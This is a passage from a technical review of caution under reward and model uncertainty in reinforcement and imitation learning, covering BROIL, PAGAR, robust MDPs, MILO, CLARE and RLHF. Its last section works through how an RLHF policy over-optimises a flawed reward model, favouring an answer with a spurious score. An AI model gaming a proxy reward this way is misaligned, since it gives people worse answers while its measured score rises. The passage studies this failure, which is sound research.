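In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The reward at each step is b times the cart's position, which is negative to the left of the centre. The agent considers seven values of b, from −1 to 0.2, equally likely. Their average is −0.4, so the left side earns a positive reward on average, but its reward would be negative if b were 0.2. The centre earns zero whatever b is. As λ fell, the trained policies achieved a better CVaR and a lower expected return.

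This test was easy to pass. The return under any b is b × M, where M is the expected discounted sum of the cart's positions. When M is negative, the expected return is −0.4M and the CVaR at α = 0.95 is 0.2M, so moving further left raises the expected return but lowers the CVaR. Any policy that keeps the cart to the left on balance therefore offers one of the best available trade-offs, even if it is badly trained. The exact optimum would jump from the centre to as far left as possible once λ passed one third, so any gradual shift between the two must come from incomplete training.

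In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a goal on a table marked with a red circle. Each step inside the circle adds 2 to the reward with probability 0.8, subtracts 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. The average change is 1.4, and the CVaR at α = 0.9 is −2. If the distance to the goal did not matter, an exact optimiser would enter the circle when 1.4λ exceeded 2(1 − λ), which happens above λ = 0.59. Javed and colleagues found that the trained arm entered the circle in fewer episodes as λ decreased.

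The navigation task also went broadly as they expected. At high λ the robot cut straight through the grey patch, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the patch, and at low λ it took a longer path almost entirely outside it.

### Why full caution lost on its own measure

In the navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 had both a lower expected return and a lower CVaR than the policy trained with λ = 0.2. This looks like evidence that too much caution can worsen the bad outcomes it is meant to improve.

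An exact optimiser could not produce this result, because at λ = 0 it would find the policy with the highest CVaR. Unless the measured returns were noisy, training at λ = 0 failed to find that policy.

The two objectives were also nearly the same. Because α was 0.96, the tail contained only the value −500. A step on the patch therefore scores −500 with λ = 0 and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−500) = −399 with λ = 0.2. Both scores strongly discourage stepping on the patch, so the best routes should differ little.

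Javed and colleagues blame unstable training, which they attribute to too much focus on the tail. They suspect that the term T_i, which switches reward functions on and off, causes the instability. Suppose a policy returns 10 under one reward function and 10.1 under another, and improving either return harms the other. With λ = 0 and a tail that holds only the lowest return, the update depends only on the first function. It may push the second return below the first, and the next update then undoes the change. With λ = 0.2, every reward function has some influence on every update, which should reduce these swings.

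The switch may be only part of the explanation. Entropic risk has no such switch, yet training with it in CartPole was only about as stable. Another possible cause is noisy estimates of the effect of the −500 penalty, which dominates the objective but appears in few rollouts because a cautious robot rarely enters the patch.

A designer can detect this failure without knowing the true reward, because CVaR depends only on the policy and the sampled reward functions. A designer who wants the most cautious policy could train at several low values of λ and keep the policy with the highest CVaR. In the navigation task, they would have chosen the policy trained with λ = 0.2 over the one trained with λ = 0.

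### Picking up trash

For the remaining tasks, Javed and colleagues inferred the reward functions using Bayesian REX, which samples from a posterior based on demonstrations and a person's judgements of which of two demonstrations is better. They ran the sampler for 20,000 steps and kept 20 reward functions.

In TrashBot, a robot should collect pieces of trash from a white area and stay out of the grey region around it. The reward is a weighted sum of three features: being in the white area, being in the grey region and picking up a piece of trash. One of the researchers steered the robot by hand to make the demonstrations, and the agents received three ranked pairs. These averages come from ten training runs, with test episodes of 100 steps:

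| Method | What it learns from the demonstrations | Pieces of trash | Steps in grey region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | The demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GAIL | Behaviour that a classifier cannot tell from the demonstrations | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| RAIL | A risk-averse version of GAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Preference-based RL | The single most likely reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Bayesian REX | The mean reward function | 1.6 | 1.2 |
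| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.8 | The soft-robust objective over the posterior | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The first three methods cannot use rankings, so they received only the better demonstration from each pair. Bayesian REX is the most informative comparison, because it infers its posterior the same way as PG-BROIL and optimises what PG-BROIL would optimise at λ = 1. PG-BROIL collected about five times as much trash as Bayesian REX.

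Javed and colleagues traced the difference to the white area. The better demonstrations spent more time there, so being in it looked valuable in itself, and the mean reward function gave it about the same weight as picking up trash. An agent can spend all 100 steps in the white area but picks up only a few pieces of trash, so under this function it can earn most of its reward without collecting anything. But many of the sampled reward functions gave the white area a negative weight, so an agent that hedged against them could not do well just by staying there.

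This explanation accounts for the training better than for the objective. The trash lies inside the white area, so a robot collecting trash still earns the full reward for being there. The best policy for the mean reward function would therefore also collect as much trash as it could, and the risk-neutral agent's poor score looks largely like another failure of training. Javed and colleagues suggest that the preference-based agent got stuck in a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves. The tail term may have helped mainly by reducing a distracting reward. Solving a small version of TrashBot exactly would show how much of the benefit came from hedging.

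PG-BROIL's near-perfect avoidance of the grey region also did not hold up in a further comparison with GAIL, although its lead in collecting trash did. With the same amount of training, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.04 steps in the grey region, about twenty times as many as before. GAIL spent 0.35 steps there when it trained for 82 times as long, but it collected only 3.3 pieces.

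### Why the mean reward led into unseen territory

The second task with demonstrations is closer to the central problem of an unfamiliar floor or object. Javed and colleagues returned to Reacher and gave the agents five ranked pairs in which the uncertain region was far from both the arm and the goal. No demonstration entered it. In training and testing, they moved the goal at random, so the region sometimes lay in the way. The averages below come from three training runs, with test episodes of 200 steps:

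| Method | Steps in uncertain region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Preference-based RL | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.15 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

GAIL and RAIL avoided the uncertain region but hardly ever reached the target. Only Bayesian REX and PG-BROIL did the task well, and PG-BROIL spent an eighth as long in the uncertain region as Bayesian REX did.

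Under the posterior, the target was almost certainly good, but there was no information about the region, and its sampled weights ranged from −1 to +1. If the prior treats good and bad alike, the true posterior mean for the region is zero, because a positive weight and the matching negative one fit the demonstrations equally well. An average of 20 samples will still miss zero by chance, typically by about 0.13 if the weights are spread evenly between −1 and +1. In this experiment the mean came out positive, which favoured entering the region in the risk-neutral arm, although no demonstration had shown that the region was good.

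If the error had been negative, the arm would have stayed out of the region, and the two agents might have looked much the same. If it had been exactly zero, the risk-neutral arm would have treated the region as empty table and taken the shortest path through it. Using the single most likely reward function is no better, because the demonstrations don't determine the sign of the region's weight.

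The tail term makes PG-BROIL much less sensitive to this accident. At α = 0.9, the tail is the worst two of the 20 samples. Suppose the mean weight for the region is 0.1 and those two samples average −0.9. With λ = 0.15, a step in the region scores 0.015 − 0.765 = −0.75, and a small change in the mean would barely change that score.

Caution did not measurably reduce time at the target here. PG-BROIL spent slightly longer there than Bayesian REX, but with only three training runs and standard deviations above 60 steps, the difference may be chance. The measures could not show every loss from caution, because they count each step in the uncertain region as a failure. In the earlier version of Reacher, the same region was worth 1.4 a step on average. If it had been valuable here too, PG-BROIL would have lost reward by avoiding it, and the table would still have counted the avoidance as a success.

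### Boxing

In the Atari game Boxing, two players score by hitting each other. Javed and colleagues briefly trained an agent, used four of its mediocre games as demonstrations and ranked them by score, which gave three preferences. The reward had features for hitting the opponent, getting hit and staying away.

Both the mean and the most likely reward function gave a high weight to hitting. Agents that optimised one of these functions stayed close to their opponent and ignored the risk of being hit. PG-BROIL, with λ = 0.3, also tried to avoid being hit, because some plausible reward functions penalised being hit. Its average score, counting hits landed minus hits taken, was 23.9 with a standard deviation of 13.5, while no other method averaged more than 1.7.

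This result is better evidence for hedging than TrashBot, because staying close to the opponent involves a real conflict between the features. It also shows that a cautious agent can score higher under the true reward. The demonstrations left out most of the penalty for getting hit, and an objective that gave weight to the possible penalty came closer to the true reward than the average did. But the result is based on three training runs and one choice of λ.

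### Choosing λ without the true reward

Javed and colleagues report a different λ for each of these tasks:

| Task | Ranked pairs | Training runs | α | λ | Total weight on the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | 3 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 24% on the worst sample |
| Reacher | 5 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 87% on the worst two |
| Boxing | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 73% on the worst two |

The last column gives the result of applying the update rule to 20 equally likely samples, with tail weights that add up to one. The three settings differ considerably. The TrashBot agent's update depends mostly on the whole posterior, while the Reacher agent's depends mostly on two samples.

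Javed and colleagues describe the λ values for TrashBot and Boxing as the best ones. In TrashBot they judged this by trash collected and steps in the grey region, the same measures they used to compare PG-BROIL with its rivals. Choosing λ this way favours PG-BROIL, although this alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap in trash collected. A more serious problem is that a designer who needs imitation learning has no true reward to check λ against. The experiments show that some λ works well, but not that anyone could have found it in advance.

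The level α is easier to set but also matters. Javed and colleagues found that λ had little or no effect when α was 0.8 or lower, presumably because a tail containing at least a fifth of the samples behaves much like the whole set. At higher levels, the tail contains very few samples, and a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 5% has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 independent samples.

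*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) addresses this weakness by treating the distribution over rewards as uncertain too. Like BROIL, it combines an average with a measure of the tail, but it makes both robust to errors in the distribution, whereas BROIL treats its samples as accurate. It measures the tail with value at risk instead of the CVaR used in BROIL.

One way to set λ in advance is to base it on the stakes, since λ fixes the minimum gain in CVaR required for each unit of expected return lost. That minimum is 4 units at λ = 0.8, 0.43 at λ = 0.3 and 0.18 at λ = 0.15. A designer can choose this rate without knowing the true reward, by deciding how much average performance to give up for a given amount of protection. The three reported rates were chosen from test results, and there is no obvious reason to require nine times as much protection per unit of lost return for a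 trash-collecting robot as for a boxing agent.

A designer could also train policies at several values of λ, compare their expected return and CVaR under the posterior, and stop where further caution would lower expected return too much. This would catch failures like the one at λ = 0, but it relies on the posterior just as much as BROIL does. Tuning λ on similar tasks with known rewards would avoid that problem, but good values may not transfer to the new task. The reported values range from 0.15 to 0.8 across three simple tasks. Alternatively, the designer could show the demonstrator rollouts from several policies and ask which are better, but the agent might make better use of these new preferences by updating its posterior.

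### Minimax regret with trained policies

*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) applies Regan and Boutilier's minimax regret to trained policies. It uses no probabilities, so it has no λ to set. Its admissible set contains the reward functions whose fit to the demonstrations meets a threshold δ. In one version, a reward function qualifies if the demonstrator's return is within a fixed margin of the best possible return, much as in Huang and colleagues' method.

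Regret is hard to compute for a trained policy because it requires the best possible return under each reward function. PAGAR estimates that return by training a second policy, called the antagonist. Each round has three steps:

1. Train the antagonist to do as well as possible under the current reward function.
2. Train the agent's own policy, the protagonist, under the same reward function, using rollouts from both policies.
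3. Change the reward function to widen the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if the function stops fitting the demonstrations.

In an example from Zhou and Li, a policy must visit two particular states, each with a probability of at least one half, within five steps. To do so, it must take a certain first action with a probability between 0.5 and 0.70. The reward function that best fits the demonstrations rewards only one of the two states. Its optimal policy always takes that action and reaches the other state less than a quarter of the time, so it fails. Minimax regret succeeds as long as δ is below 1.1. The best reward function scores about 2.8, so this limit admits functions that fit much less well, and a designer who set δ too close to the best score would make the set of reward functions too narrow to help.

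A set of reward functions can also be too wide. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that once the set contains enough functions, no policy can do well under all of them. Suppose there are two states, and the set contains one function that rewards being in the first and another that rewards being in the second. With no discounting, the best an agent can do is alternate between the states, which loses half of the attainable reward under either function.

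So δ raises the same difficulty as λ. A later version of the work, *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024), proves that the protagonist will be acceptable if the set contains reward functions that match the task closely and some policy has low regret across the whole set. A designer cannot check the first condition without knowing the task's true objective. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a narrow set and adjusting it according to how well the agent learns, which again requires a way to judge the result.

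Zhou and Li's experiments suggest that this kind of adversary can improve performance. Agents that saw only a small area in front of them had to use ten demonstrations from a simple maze to learn policies in mazes with more obstacles or a different layout. PAGAR did better than GAIL and two other imitation methods. In simulated walking and running tasks, it reached about the same performance as the method it was compared with, in fewer rounds of training. When they combined PAGAR with a method that learns from fixed data, the average score rose in three of four tasks and stayed the same in the other. The largest gain was from 80.8 to 92.9.

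These results count against the idea that planning for a worst case always makes an agent too cautious. They are weaker evidence about safety, because Zhou and Li measured success at the task and not harm along the way. They also did not test an agent that averaged over the same set of reward functions, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from minimax regret and how much from simply considering many reward functions.

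### Caution with good and bad posteriors

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using 100 random 8-by-8 grids. Each agent had five demonstrations of five steps. One policy maximised expected return over the posterior, and the other maximised the tail of the return under the same posterior (CVaR at α = 0.9). They then scored both policies under a known reward.

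They repeated the test with three ways of computing the posterior. ValueWalk is an accurate but slow sampling method. QVIRL, their own method, trains a neural network to approximate the posterior and can handle much larger problems. AVRIL is an earlier approximation that proved badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 90% for QVIRL.

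In the results, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. The last two columns show every policy's score under ValueWalk's posterior.

| Posterior | Policy maximises | True return | Expected return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
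| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With the accurate posterior, caution made almost no difference to the true return. With QVIRL, it lowered true return by 3.9 points and expected return by 16.8 points, while the 0.7 gain in CVaR was well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tail of the posterior less well than the mean. If so, its cautious policy gave up return to avoid the wrong dangers.

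With AVRIL, caution improved the policy from worse than random to mediocre. This suggests that a tail objective can limit the damage from a bad posterior, but a better posterior helped far more. Even QVIRL's risk-neutral policy scored 34 points higher than AVRIL's cautious one. QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels, whereas Javed and colleagues' agents relied on two or three hand-made features. But Bajgar and colleagues compared the mean with CVaR only on the grids, so their results don't show whether caution helps at the scale of the Atari games.

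The truly optimal policy had a CVaR of −4.1 under ValueWalk's posterior, far below that of either learned policy. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, and the optimal policy did not avoid the others, some of which were possibly harmful under the posterior. An agent with only the demonstrations as evidence would have been right to reject that policy as too risky. With the accurate posterior, both agents fell about 25 points short of the optimum, and the choice between mean and CVaR changed the true return by less than one point. The agents fell short because they lacked information about the reward, which demonstrations from other parts of the grid could have supplied.

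## Experiments where the dynamics or the missing data are the threat

An agent that knows its objective exactly can still be too cautious. It may not know how the world responds to its actions, and if it plans for the worst response, it may refuse a route that usually works. It may also have to learn from a fixed set of records, without trying anything out. Designers often penalise such an agent for entering situations the records don't cover, and the penalty rules out good routes along with dangerous ones.

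Suppose the robot at the edge of the rug has the correct scores for both routes, −1 for crossing and −2.71 for going round, but its records cover only the tiles. Any penalty above 1.71 for an unrecorded move makes it go round, which scores 1.71 less than crossing. A heavier penalty doesn't increase that loss, because a recorded route exists. If the records covered neither route, a heavy enough penalty would keep the robot where it is.

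### An adversary that chooses how the world responds

A robust Markov decision process keeps the reward fixed and replaces the transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, called an uncertainty set. The planner maximises its return under the worst member of the set. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, note that this problem is NP-hard in general. Researchers therefore usually assume rectangularity, meaning that the worst-case transition probabilities in one state do not constrain those in another. This makes the problem tractable but can make the planner too cautious.

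Suppose a robot has to drive down a corridor of ten tiles. It knows that exactly one tile is slippery and that it will slip there half the time, but not which tile it is. Arriving scores 10, and a slip scores −5 and ends the trip. Whichever tile is slippery, the robot arrives with probability one half and its expected score is 2.5, so it should go. A rectangular adversary can make all ten tiles slippery at once, which cuts the robot's chance of arriving to 0.1% and its expected score to about −5. The robot then stays put because of a case it knows is impossible. The Lavaland planner that took the worst reward function separately at every step combined incompatible worst cases in the same way, so uncertain rewards can cause the same excessive caution.

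Other researchers used probabilities to limit the pessimism. Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* presented value at risk as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of an uncertain model. Xu and Mannor's *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) used nested uncertainty sets, each with its own confidence level. Lobo and colleagues applied the soft-robust objective to a posterior over transition models.

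The problem Lobo and colleagues study is much harder to solve than BROIL's. BROIL's linear program works because a policy has the same occupancy frequencies under every reward function. Under uncertain dynamics, the same policy visits different states in each model, and Lobo and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard even for a risk-neutral planner. Such a planner can treat its mean reward function as certain, but not its mean transition model. Suppose two tiles in a row are either both safe or both certain to make the robot slip, with equal probability. The robot gets across with probability 0.5, but in the average model each tile is independently safe half the time, so the probability is 0.25.

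Lobo and colleagues also examined the optimizer's curse, a common argument for pessimism. A planner that picks the option with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, and the estimates for poorly known options have the largest errors. They proved that the curse disappears for a risk-neutral planner that averages its return over a correct posterior, meaning that its estimated return matches its actual return on average. For a more cautious soft-robust planner, the actual return is on average at least as high as the estimate.

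They illustrated this on random problems with five states, three actions and 100 observed transitions. Planning with the observed frequencies gave badly inflated estimates, and averaging over the posterior removed the bias. The same reasoning applies to a posterior over reward functions, because the planner's estimate is already the average true return given the data. Correcting for over-optimism therefore justifies caution only when the posterior is wrong or missing.

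### What worst-case dynamics cost in experiments

*Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2018) compared three agents. The aggressive agent optimised its return under a single "nominal" model, the robust agent planned for the worst model in a set, and the "soft-robust" agent maximised its average return over the set. The soft-robust objective has no CVaR term, so it is risk-neutral in BROIL's terms.

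In their simplest test, the agent chooses between founding a startup, teaching and an intermediate career. The startup scores 100,000 if it succeeds and −100,000 if it fails. The intermediate career scores 5,000 or −100, and teaching scores 2,000 or 0. All three have the same probability of success, which is 0.8 in the nominal model and ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 in the uncertainty set. These scores give the following expected values:

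| Probability of success | Startup | Intermediate | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −80,000 | 410 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2,450 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 60,000 | 3,980 | 1,600 |

Derman and colleagues found that the aggressive agent earned the most under the nominal model but did worst when success was unlikely. The robust agent's reward was stable but lower than the soft-robust agent's. They attribute this to the robust agent's pessimism.

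The expected values don't support that explanation. At a success rate of 0.1, the worst in the set, the intermediate career is worth 410 and teaching 200. An exact worst-case planner would choose the intermediate career, and so would a planner that averaged over the set using either of Derman and colleagues' weightings. Teaching would be better only if the adversary could push the success rate below about 0.03. The robust agent's lower reward probably came from how it was trained, or from a harsher adversary than the one described.

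Their other tests varied the length of a pole balanced on a cart and the mass of a pendulum. The robust agents again gave up reward near the nominal model for stability away from it, and the aggressive pendulum agent sometimes did worse than the robust one. However, Derman and colleagues scored each pendulum agent by its best average over 200 episodes, because results varied so much from one to the next. That measure leaves out many of the bad episodes that robustness should prevent.

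Lobo and colleagues tested their methods on four problems with known rewards. They compared the results with those of an earlier robust method that takes its uncertainty set from a Bayesian confidence region, which is large enough to contain the true model with a chosen probability.

In the first problem, a farmer chooses among five levels of pesticide use, and the agent has 300 recorded transitions from a single episode. The policy that was best for the average model earned the most on average but had a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. The confidence-region policy was safer but earned less on average, and it still had a long tail of heavy losses. In the second problem, a shop orders stock without knowing customer demand, and the agent has 50 recorded transitions. The confidence-region policy did very poorly, which Lobo and colleagues attribute to the size of its uncertainty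 set.

The third problem was a simulation of chemotherapy. On the models used for training, putting more weight on CVaR improved CVaR and lowered the mean, as expected. This pattern held only partly on new models drawn from the same posterior. A designer who estimates the benefit of caution from the training samples may therefore overestimate it. The same risk arises when using only a few samples of reward functions.

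In the last problem, an agent swims up a river against the current, with only 15 recorded transitions to learn from. Each stroke upstream succeeds with probability 0.2, and the current sweeps the agent back with probability 0.5. The policy with the highest CVaR was trained with three-quarters of the weight on CVaR (λ = 0.25 in BROIL's notation), rather than all of it. Javed and colleagues found the same in their navigation task. In the river experiment, this could be because Lobo and colleagues tested on new samples and because their scalable algorithm uses a rectangular approximation, so it doesn't optimise CVaR exactly.

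### Imitation that guards against bad luck

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two neural networks against each other. One is the agent's policy. The other is a classifier D(s, a), which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the agent and not from the demonstrator. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy in the environment and record what it does.
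2. Train the classifier to separate the agent's pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. Update the policy to reduce its average cost, log D(s, a).

If the agent and the demonstrator drive over tile equally often, D is 0.5 there and the cost is −0.69. If only the agent drives over the rug, D is 1 there and the cost is 0. Tile has the lower cost, so the agent learns to avoid the rug. The agent's best response is to match the demonstrator, as it was against LPAL's adversary with free signs.

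An agent that matches its demonstrator's average behaviour can still have more very bad runs. To address this, Santara and colleagues' risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL) adds the CVaR of whole-run cost to GAIL's objective, so training puts extra weight on the worst runs. Lacotte and colleagues' risk-sensitive version, RS-GAIL, compares the agent with the demonstrator on a combination of the mean and CVaR of the cost. The agent then tries to match the demonstrator's attitude to risk as well as their average behaviour.

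In both methods, the tail consists of unlucky runs scored by a single cost function. If a robot's wheels never slip, every run across an unfamiliar patch has the same cost, so the CVaR equals the mean and the extra term adds no caution, even if the demonstrations do not rule out that the patch is ruinous. BROIL has the opposite limitation, as it does not account for bad luck. In Javed and colleagues' Reacher test, where the danger was an unknown reward, RAIL scored almost the same as GAIL.

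### Penalties for leaving the recorded data

GAIL has to run its policy in the environment throughout training, which may be unsafe for a car or a medical treatment. Offline imitation uses only recorded data. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, gave their agent a very small set of demonstrated state-action pairs and a million transitions recorded from a worse policy. Their method, MILO, trains four neural networks on those transitions to predict the next state. The penalty b(s, a) is the largest disagreement between any two of the networks, which tends to be high where data are scarce. The agent then trains inside the learned model to minimise

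max over f of [E(f + b) − E_demo(f)],

where f is a cost function chosen by an adversary, the first average is over the agent's simulated behaviour and the second is over the demonstrations.

Chang and colleagues proved that the agent does not need data from everywhere. For a version of MILO with a suitably scaled penalty, they showed that, with high probability, the agent's extra cost compared with the demonstrator's is at most

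8H² × E_demo[min(σ, 1)] + 2H × √(ln(2|F| / δ) / 2n).

H is the length of the task, σ bounds the model's error, n is the number of demonstrated pairs, |F| is the number of possible cost functions and δ sets the confidence level. The first term depends on the model's error only where the demonstrator goes. Pessimism therefore loses little when the records cover the demonstrator's behaviour, just as the robot lost at most 1.71 when they covered the tiles.

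However, the guarantee is informative only if the model is very accurate. With H = 100 and a cost between 0 and 1 per step, no policy can do worse than the demonstrator by more than 100. The first term of the guarantee alone exceeds 100 unless the average model error along the demonstrator's path is below about 0.125%.

Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated robots, varying the quality of the policy that produced the million transitions. A score of 1 matches the demonstrator:

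| Robot | Original records | Records from a policy about half as good | Records of random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Poorer coverage usually lowered the score, sometimes to almost nothing. A low score could mean that the penalty kept the agent close to useless records, or that the agent trained in a bad model.

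Chang and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it. Without it, training on Hopper and Walker2d was less stable and final performance was worse. Some pessimism therefore helped, but a test with and without the penalty cannot show the point at which more pessimism becomes harmful. The penalty weights they used ranged from one ten-millionth for Walker2d to 5,000 times that for Humanoid, so a weight that suits one robot may not suit another.

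### Where more caution lowered return

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of caution in *CLARE*. CLARE also learns a model from recorded data, but it builds its pessimism into the reward function. It raises the reward of demonstrated state-action pairs and lowers the reward of pairs that its policy visits in simulation. It counts a recorded pair as reliable if the model's estimated uncertainty there is at most a threshold u, between 0 and 1, so a lower u means more caution.

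If a demonstrated pair is above the threshold, its weight in CLARE's formula exactly cancels the reward increase it would otherwise have received. CLARE then spreads the cancelled amount evenly over all the trusted pairs, including those from the weaker policy.

Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 demonstrated pairs are above the threshold, and the trusted pairs are 4,000 from the demonstrator and 4,000 from a weaker policy. CLARE redistributes a fifth of the demonstrator's influence, half of it to the weaker policy's behaviour. More caution therefore means discarding more of what the demonstrator did.

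Yue and colleagues report these returns for u = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, in that order:

| Robot | Demonstrations and random data | Demonstrations and medium-quality data | Demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,897 / 2,990 / 1,083 | 3,335 / 3,681 / 3,275 | 4,675 / 4,958 / 4,742 |
| Hopper | 1,187 / 1,841 / 1,508 | 1,722 / 2,108 / 1,964 | 1,954 / 2,606 / 2,328 |
| Ant | 2,048 / 1,496 / 1,337 | 3,568 / 3,806 / 2,635 | 2,747 / 3,926 / 3,330 |
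| HalfCheetah | 453 / 1,119 / 849 | 4,955 / 4,350 / 4,000 | 5,050 / 4,942 / 4,542 |

The middle setting beat the least cautious one in all twelve cases and the most cautious one in nine. The most cautious setting did worse than the least cautious one in six. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise. But on Ant with demonstrations only, the most cautious setting scored 30% lower than the middle one, which is too large a gap to be noise given that the standard deviations for CLARE's main results with the same kind of data were below 90.

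These figures conflict with the paper's main text, which describes a wider sweep and concludes that performance improves as u falls. The table supports the narrower conclusion that moderate caution helped and that the effect of further caution depended on the robot and the data.

CLARE's theory would not have given a designer the right threshold. Yue and colleagues derive their ideal weights by minimising an upper bound on how far the agent falls short of the demonstrator. Under that bound, the agent should abandon a demonstrated action if the model's error there, multiplied by 2γ / (1 − γ), is more than 2 above the smallest such value anywhere. With their discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 198, so about one percentage point of extra error is enough. The bound is this strict because it assumes that every prediction error does the greatest possible harm. In practice, they chose whichever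 of the three values of u gave the highest score in each experiment. As with λ in PG-BROIL, a designer without the true reward could not do this.

### Newer work on disturbances and model errors

An agent's own mistakes can take it off the demonstrated path into unfamiliar states, and so can wind or an error in the model. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) combines separate methods for these two causes. The first, Taylor series imitation learning, trains the agent to match both the demonstrator's actions and how those actions change with small changes in the state. The second, an adaptive controller, compensates for disturbances and model errors while the system runs.

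*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) adds explicit safety constraints and demonstrates the approach on a simulated drone that has to avoid unsafe regions. A controller that corrects for wind lets a drone keep to its planned route, whereas a purely pessimistic planner might have to stay further from every obstacle. But the designer has to specify the unsafe regions, and an agent with an uncertain reward may not know which regions those are.

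### Familiar places that nobody wants the robot to enter

The penalties in MILO and CLARE depend on how well the agent can predict what will happen. Suppose a vacuuming robot's records include a week of random driving, much of it over rugs. Its networks make similar predictions about driving on rugs, so MILO's penalty there is close to zero, even though the records don't show whether the owner minds. A robot trained with MILO may still avoid rugs, because MILO also trains it to match the owner's demonstrations. CLARE could go wrong more easily, because it gives extra reward to state-action pairs whose outcomes the model predicts reliably, whether they came from the demonstrator or from random driving.

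Yue and colleagues' results are consistent with this risk. With 5,000 demonstrated pairs alone, HalfCheetah scored 1,714. Adding 5,000 medium-quality pairs raised this to 4,889, but adding 5,000 random pairs lowered it to 1,114. Adding random pairs changed the other three robots' scores by less than 5%. More random driving would teach the vacuuming robot how its wheels behave on a rug, but it would still need its owner to tell it whether it should be on the rug.

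## Experiments with language models trained on human preferences

To find out what people want from a language model, a company can show them two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. But these comparisons cover only a tiny share of the answers the model could give, so the model's objective remains uncertain. The usual way to train on such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) connects with methods for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

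In these experiments, a policy is aggressive if it optimises the learned reward so strongly that its answers get worse by human standards, and overly cautious if it barely improves on the model it started from.

### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF usually has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on good example answers. The result is the starting model, π₀.
2. Collect comparisons and train a reward model, a neural network that gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y).
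3. Train the policy π to maximise E[r(x, y)] − η × KL(π, π₀).

KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and the KL weight η sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Most experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, for the third step. A simpler alternative is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n optimises the score more strongly.

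The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model of how people compare answers:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. As with demonstrations, more than one reward function fits the data, because adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### How a policy over-optimises its reward

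*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. The starting model produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare third answer and 0 for the others, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

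The best policy for a given KL weight gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / η). With these numbers, lowering η has the following effect:

| | Starting model | η = 0.1 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the third answer | 2% | 9% | 23% | 86% |
| Average learned reward | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Average true acceptability | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

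The learned reward keeps rising, while the true acceptability rises and then falls. At first, the policy mainly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, and the reward model ranks these two correctly. Later, it shifts probability to the rare answer that the reward model overrates. A very high η would avoid this, but the true acceptability would stay close to 0.74.

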